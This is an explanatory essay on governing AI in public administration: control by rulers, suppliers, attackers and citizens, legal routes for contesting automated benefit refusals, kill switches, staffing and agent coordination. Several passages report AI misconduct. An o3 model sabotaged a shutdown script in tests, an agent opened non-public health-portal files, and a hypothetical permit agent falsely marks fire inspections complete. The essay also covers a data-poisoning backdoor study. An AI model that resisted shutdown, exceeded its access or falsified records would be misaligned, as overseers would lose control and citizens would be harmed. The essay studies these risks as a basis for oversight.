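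But someone has to decide what counts as unlawful. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law in some emergencies, and no court had ruled on Yoon's decree when the troops set out. An AI that accepted his order because he was the president would have helped to clear the building. To refuse, it would have needed its own interpretation of the constitution, which would have come from the company or ministry that trained it.

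A ruler can also change the law first. East German law allowed border guards to shoot at people who tried to escape to the West, and an AI that simply followed that law would have fired. After reunification, German courts convicted some of the guards anyway, ruling that the law had violated basic human rights.

Governments could avoid part of this problem by listing specific acts that an AI must always refuse, such as stopping legislators from meeting. In South Korea this one rule might have been enough, because a majority of the National Assembly can demand the end of martial law. Political opponents can also agree on such a rule more easily before they know which of them will be in power. However, anyone who controls the system's updates could delete the rule.

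### The company that supplies the model

Most governments buy their AI models, so a company may control the updates and the off switch. The company has also shaped the model's goals through training.

American military contracts show how much power this can give a supplier. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026 the department insisted on using Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop these limits, the government told its agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. The United States could turn to other suppliers, but a small country that had built its administration around one company's model would find this harder.

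A supplier can also withdraw a service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. OpenAI had earlier cut off the chatbot that was running for mayor of Cheyenne. Many people will welcome a company's refusal to help with mass surveillance, but voters did not choose the company, and it could also cut off a housing office during a dispute over an unpaid bill.

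An update to a governing AI can be much harder to notice than a shutdown. Suppose a city's permit software approves 70 percent of applications, and an update lowers this to 69 percent. If the city receives 800 applications a month, the update would cause eight more refusals, but chance typically moves the monthly number by about 13 in either direction. The city would need many months of records to detect the change, and by then the supplier might have updated the model again.

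The authorities classified some of AKSHI's tenders as state secrets, which makes dependence harder to judge because outsiders cannot easily check what the agency agreed to. Tirana Times also reports that companies that won AKSHI contracts had very high profit margins. This is a reason to ask how much competition the companies faced, though it does not prove that anyone rigged the tenders.

A government could instead run an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer could not then switch the model off or change it. But the model would still have whatever behaviors its training gave it, including any hidden ones. The government would need skilled staff to maintain it, and they would gain much of the power the developer had lost.

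### An outside attacker

In July 2022 a cyberattack forced Albania to close its online government services temporarily. Albania blamed Iran for the attack and broke off diplomatic relations with it. American investigators found that the hackers had first entered the network about 14 months earlier.

Those hackers eventually destroyed data, which made the attack obvious. An attacker who gained access to a governing AI might prefer to leave it running. He could change a few inspection records so that the software postponed repairs at a power station, or add false debts to the files of people who criticised his government. Officials would probably mistake the results for ordinary administrative errors.

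An attacker might not need to enter the network, because AI companies train their models partly on text from the internet. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Making a model favour one bidder would probably be harder, and the study does not show how many documents that would take.

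### The citizens

In a democracy, citizens are supposed to control the goals through elections, but elections are a slow way to direct an AI. Albanians could not vote on Diella in the May 2025 election, because Rama announced the appointment four months later. Those who oppose Diella can vote for another party at the next election, but many of them may still prefer Rama's party for other reasons.

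A government could consult citizens more often by having its AI read their comments on each plan, but a small group might then pose as the public. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments when it consulted the public about internet regulation in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million, and a campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for another 8.5 million. If an AI had set its goals by counting those comments, the student and the campaign would have largely determined those goals, and the AI would have reported them as the public's wishes.

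Citizens have even less influence over the other means of control. They can ask a court or their representatives to act, but only if they suspect that something is wrong. Jorida Tabaku, an Albanian opposition politician, warned that AI could become a "black box" that centralises power if the institutions behind it lack integrity, according to Digi24.

### When no one is in control

Even if someone holds each of the powers over a governing AI, nobody may control the result. Albania's opposition asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella helped a fraud. The Constitutional Court has since said that the official with the legal power remains responsible. Albanians now know whom to blame, but the official understands the system no better than before.

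AI agents can also do things nobody has authorised. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The people who run such a portal cannot set the goals of somebody else's agent, update it or switch it off. They can only control access to their own files, so they have to protect those files against agents they may never have heard of.

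In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It is encouraging that OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it. But a government that buys a model depends partly on the company's own tests and its willingness to delay a product that could earn it a lot of money.

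An agent inside a government would often start with wide access because it needs it to be useful. Suppose a minister tells a permit agent to clear a backlog by Friday, and the IT agency has let it edit inspection records so that it doesn't have to ask about each file. The agent finds that 40 applications lack a fire inspection, marks the inspections as complete and issues the permits. The minister only wanted faster permits, and no attacker was involved. He could switch the agent off at any time, but he wouldn't know he had a reason to until he found out that nobody had inspected the buildings.

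## How a governing AI could be challenged, corrected or removed

Officials who run an AI system may not know it has made a mistake, but a person whose request it refused often has good reason to suspect one. Contestability is that person's ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The mother who asked for extra housing benefit because her son uses a wheelchair would need to do all three, because the benefit office's software never passed on the physiotherapist's report and an official with six minutes for each file approved the refusal.

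Which rules protect her depends on where she lives.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they offer her | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | Protection from important decisions that software makes alone, with exceptions | Decisions in which an official takes a real part |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk AI and the public bodies that use it | Notice, an explanation and trained human overseers | Most of these duties start only in December 2027 |
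| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | States, cities and software that only follows fixed rules |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | Notice, an explanation and, for high-impact systems, a final decision by a person | Provinces, cities and national security systems |

### The notice

A letter refusing someone a public benefit might not mention that software was used in the decision. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and an office that uses one to make or assist a decision about someone will have to tell that person. But a law known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They were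 originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. As adopted in 2024, the act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so an office with old software might have even longer.

Canadian federal departments generally have to tell people in plain language that a decision will involve software. The memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, doesn't require American agencies to do this. Abiri notes that the 2024 memorandum it replaced did require notice.

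The mother can appeal without knowing that the office used AI. But the main question in her case is which of her documents the software read, and knowing about the AI lets her ask it.

### The reasons

Her letter gives a reason and cites the correct regulation, but it doesn't mention the missing report.

The AI Act includes a right to a clear explanation of the system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right is in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties, so it is less clear when people could use it. Under the GDPR, people can already ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In February 2025, in a case about a customer refused a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula. It has to explain which personal data it used and how.

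An answer of that kind could help the mother, because a list of the five documents the model used would show her that the sixth and seventh were missing. Abiri suggests that where a system cannot explain each decision, its operators could publish stable principles stating what it is trying to do. Those would not help her, because the housing office could have excellent principles and still have mishandled her file. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, which would not help her either.

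### Review by a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A benefits office would normally rely on such a law, which must contain suitable safeguards.

The office could also argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, because an official clicked "approve". The Court of Justice made this argument harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit-scoring company itself makes automated decisions if lenders draw strongly on its scores. National courts would have to decide whether the same reasoning covers a draft refusal that an official barely reads.

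The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft that member states discussed in early 2026 dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

In the United States, the main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact, even if a person oversees it, but an agency can conclude in writing that a particular system is not. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the federal personnel office generally does not consider AI a principal basis for a hiring decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record, but does if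 the official merely ratifies the AI's output.

The distinction is sensible, and by that standard the official with six minutes ratified the refusal. But agencies assess their own procedures, and an agency that calls its review independent avoids a lot of testing and monitoring. Canada's directive has a similar weakness. It sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two, but departments determine the level by filling in a questionnaire themselves. Requiring a person to decide also doesn't ensure that they have enough time to do it.

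A review is useful only if the reviewer has the whole file, enough time to read it and the power to change the result. This need not be expensive. If an office refuses 10,000 claims a year and half of those claimants appeal, reviewing each file for 40 minutes takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two officials. Even if AI made appealing so easy that everyone did it, the office would need only about four officials.

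### The court

A judge can examine only the evidence that still exists. The US National Archives tells agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. Material that an agency relies on in a decision may be a record, but the agency may be allowed to destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the next one. The draft refusal and the ranking of the mother's documents might therefore be gone before she reached a court, unless a lawsuit or another rule required the agency to keep them. The AI Act will require public bodies to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which may also be too short.

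The mother probably could not sue under M-25-21, because it is an instruction from the White House to agencies. The American constitution offers more protection for some claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments, but this protects her less clearly because she is asking for a new payment.

A court can stop a government from using an algorithm, as happened in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some lost many hours, and their lawyers discovered that the software mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy. A judge stopped its use in 2018 because the state had not properly consulted the public. The ruling was a victory for the patients, but the state could still adopt another algorithm if it followed the correct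 procedure.

### Repairing the system

If the mother wins, her family gets the money, but the software keeps leaving out other families' reports. If one in 20 people who are wrongly refused appeals, an office that corrects only those cases leaves 19 out of 20 mistakes in place. Abiri therefore wants remedies to fix the rule as well as the outcome. Here the office would have to find every refusal in which the software had left out a medical report, reopen those files, fix the software's search and test it again.

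M-25-21 requires agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum requirements, which include testing, monitoring and human oversight. The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and the Department of Veterans Affairs took four out of service. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Two uses at the State Department had no information about an appeal process.

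The memorandum also exempts small pilots and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements. Its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote, so it would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt, which harmed people by using simple averages.

### The figure about kill switches

PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots of AI agents and that fewer than a third have a documented "kill switch" procedure for shutting an agent down. The claim comes from Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a white paper sponsored by the software company ServiceNow. According to GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026), Market Connections surveyed more than 200 government technology executives in March 2026, and 29 percent said their agencies had such a procedure.

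The figure is therefore a share of executives, several of whom may work for the same agency, and it is not limited to those whose agencies plan to use agents. The sponsor, ServiceNow, had an interest in the result because it sells the kind of "control tower" software the paper recommends.

Market Connections found that 84 percent of respondents had documented escalation policies, which set out when to refer a problem to a more senior person. MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain* reports that only 35 percent of the 100 federal IT decision-makers surveyed had defined rules for human review or escalation, although 94 percent felt prepared on security and oversight. The surveys asked different questions, but with results this far apart, they are only a rough guide to what agencies have in place.

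A written procedure may not work either. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that a shutdown can disrupt services that depend on the AI, and that it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer has the authority to order one. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them, but it would not give a housing office its own way to shut a system down.

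The system might also interfere with its own shutdown. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was meant to shut it down, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, but they are a reason to put the switch where the AI cannot reach it. For example, the treasury could block the agent's access to the payment system. Staff should also rehearse the shutdown, because a switch that nobody has tested in real use "isn't a control", as one person told American Banker for its article *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

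### Safeguards for different failures

Public rulebooks and change logs, which Abiri proposes, help people notice changes that would otherwise go unseen. If the housing office had to record that it cut the documents it passes to the model from ten to five in March, a lawyer could connect the cut with a rise in refusals in April. Publication works less well when agencies describe their use of AI loosely. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that American agencies' public lists of AI uses are self-reported and inconsistent, and that some uses have no identifier to track them from year to year.

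An individual claimant cannot see that refusals are concentrated among disabled people, but an independent auditor can, if she can get the original files herself rather than rely on what officials tell her. The "independent reviewer" in M-25-21 is a weaker safeguard, because the reviewer works for the same agency and is required only to have had no part in developing the system.

A second AI system could check every refused claim, which is more than any team of auditors could do. Suppose the first system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, 600 of them because it left out a document. A checker that catches 90 percent of errors would leave 100. But if it reads only the documents that the first system selected, it will miss all 600 and catch 360 of the other 400, leaving 640. The checker therefore has to search the whole file.

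Buying from several suppliers protects a government if one of them withdraws its model or raises its price. Henderson and Scrimgeour want contracts to guarantee that a government can inspect a model and move it, with its data, to another provider at a reasonable cost. A reserve supplier that has never handled a real claim may be of little use in an emergency, so an office could routinely send it a tenth of the claims. However, two identical claims might then get different answers.

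Some systems stay in use only because nobody gets round to removing them. To prevent this, a council could authorise its AI for three years, after which the AI would lose its legal power unless councillors voted to renew it. Renewal can become a habit, though. The US Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, a disputed surveillance power, since passing it in 2008. Councillors would find it even harder to let a benefits system expire if nobody else could make the payments.

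### When the staff have gone

Suppose a housing office receives 1,200 claims a day and employs 100 officials, who each decide 12. It automates the work and keeps 20 of them. If it later has to switch the software off, those 20 can decide 240 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 960 a day. After 25 working days, 24,000 households are waiting. If new officials need six months of training, the backlog reaches about 120,000 before they can help.

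A minister in this position might knowingly keep a faulty system, because wrongly refusing some families would do less harm than leaving most families without a decision. He would still have the legal power to remove the AI, but in practice he could not use that power without doing more harm.

The remaining officials may also lose their skills. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to do so. An official who has approved drafts for five years may struggle to decide a difficult claim from the original documents. If AI agents have been adjusting the thresholds all that time, as some supporters propose, she may have no up-to-date manual to follow.

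Some American agencies are moving toward taking people out of the loop. In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, an Agriculture Department official said cuts to staff and resources had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable". He would still give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. A Transportation Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* wants people out of the loop for some work because they slow it down, and gave the example of a unit that handles about 500,000 inspections a year. Officials at other agencies disagreed. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that job cuts had left the tax authority with fewer people able to develop and support AI tools.

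The housing office could protect itself by having its 20 officials decide 240 randomly chosen claims a day without the software. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their decisions with the software's would show where it goes wrong. During a shutdown, they would switch to the most urgent fifth of claims, while a simple program continued existing payments at the previous month's rate. Keeping the officials would cost the office 20 salaries, but that seems a fair price for being able to turn the software off.

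It would also need technical staff. Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, a White House technology unit, said agencies need enough in-house expertise to oversee contractors, MeriTalk reported. She also wants teams to record the reasons for their decisions so that their successors know when to change course.

### A charge on asking for too much

The mother can appeal against the decision to refuse her. No single office decides to cause an overload, so there is no decision to appeal against, and the rules for shared resources have to prevent overloads before they happen.

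On the server that five AI agents shared, each could safely ask for 4 of the 20 units of computing power, but gained by asking for more at the others' expense. Suppose a unit is worth €100 to an agent's department, and the operator charges €70 for each unit requested above 4. If the other four agents ask for 4 each, the fifth faces these choices:

| Units requested | Units received | Value | Charge | Net benefit |
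|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | €400 | €0 | €400 |
| 5 | 4.54 | €454 | €70 | €384 |
| 6 | 4.96 | €496 | €140 | €356 |
| 8 | 5.56 | €556 | €280 | €276 |

Without the charge, the agent would ask for 8 and gain €156. With it, the agent does best by asking for 4. The charge also works when all the others ask for 8, because an agent that joins them instead of asking for 4 gets computing power worth only about €77 more and pays €280.

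The first extra unit an agent requests brings it only about 0.54 units of computing power, so any charge above roughly €54 is enough to deter the request. The charge should stay below €100 so that an agent can still profitably use spare capacity when the others need less. If every agent responds to the charge, none of them has to pay it.

The calculation changes if some work is much more valuable. A unit might be worth €300 to a department forecasting a flood. Its first extra request would gain it about €161, so it would pay the €70 charge and overload the server. A charge of €170 would stop it but also leave it with 4 units during a flood.

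Tradable quotas would solve this better. The flood forecasters could buy 2 units from a department that values them at €50 each, for any price between €50 and €300. Both would gain, and total demand would stay at 20. But a homelessness service with a small budget could lose every such auction to the tax office, so the operator should reserve some capacity that no department can buy.

A charge also works only if the agents try to save money. An agent whose instructions mention only the quality of its work may keep requesting too much while its department pays. A fixed limit of 4 units applies whatever the instructions are, so it is safer where an overload could hurt someone.

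### Competition law for AI agents

Sellers' agents can also cause problems by raising prices together. An agent that writes to its rivals to propose a common price could easily create an illegal agreement for its owner, but collusion is harder to prosecute when the agents exchange no messages.

Authorities have had more success against software that competitors share. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company could train its models on landlords' private data only if the data was at least a year old. This would limit what landlords can learn about each other's current rents through the software, but it would not stop unconnected agents from arriving at the same high price.

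*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes supervising the whole market in which AI agents negotiate copyright licences. Supervision would combine legal rules, technical protocols and an institution that watches for collusion and other failures. A city could apply the idea to procurement by requiring bidders' agents to keep their messages for an inspector.

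Competition law would constrain the governments themselves less. In the EU it covers economic activity, which normally excludes exercises of public power such as issuing permits. If two AI-run cities settled on the same excessive permit fee, a competition authority probably could not fine them. A national legislature would have to cap the fee at the cost of processing the permit.

### Agreements between cities and states

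A contract to share a river may be a bad one even if a court can enforce it. In 1922 negotiators for seven American states divided the Colorado River. They gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each of the upper and lower parts of its basin, based on measurements from unusually wet years. The river has carried much less this century, so the states hold rights to water that does not exist. If the negotiators had set percentages instead, the amounts would have shrunk with the river. AI systems could recalculate those amounts every day, but people would still have to agree on the percentages.

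Independent states need agreements that the members can enforce themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. AI-run states could protect a shared river in a similar way. They would do better to measure how much water each state takes than to inspect its pump software, because a state could replace the software after the inspection.

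A community may also want to refuse an AI system that a higher government imposes on it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that local institutions such as tribal governments and tenant councils should be able to authorise or reject algorithmic tools in their own areas, and that local governments should be able to turn down federal money that comes with conditions. This is a good argument when a city does not want software to decide its residents' benefits, but a much weaker one when a city refuses a limit on how much water it takes, because people downstream would have less.
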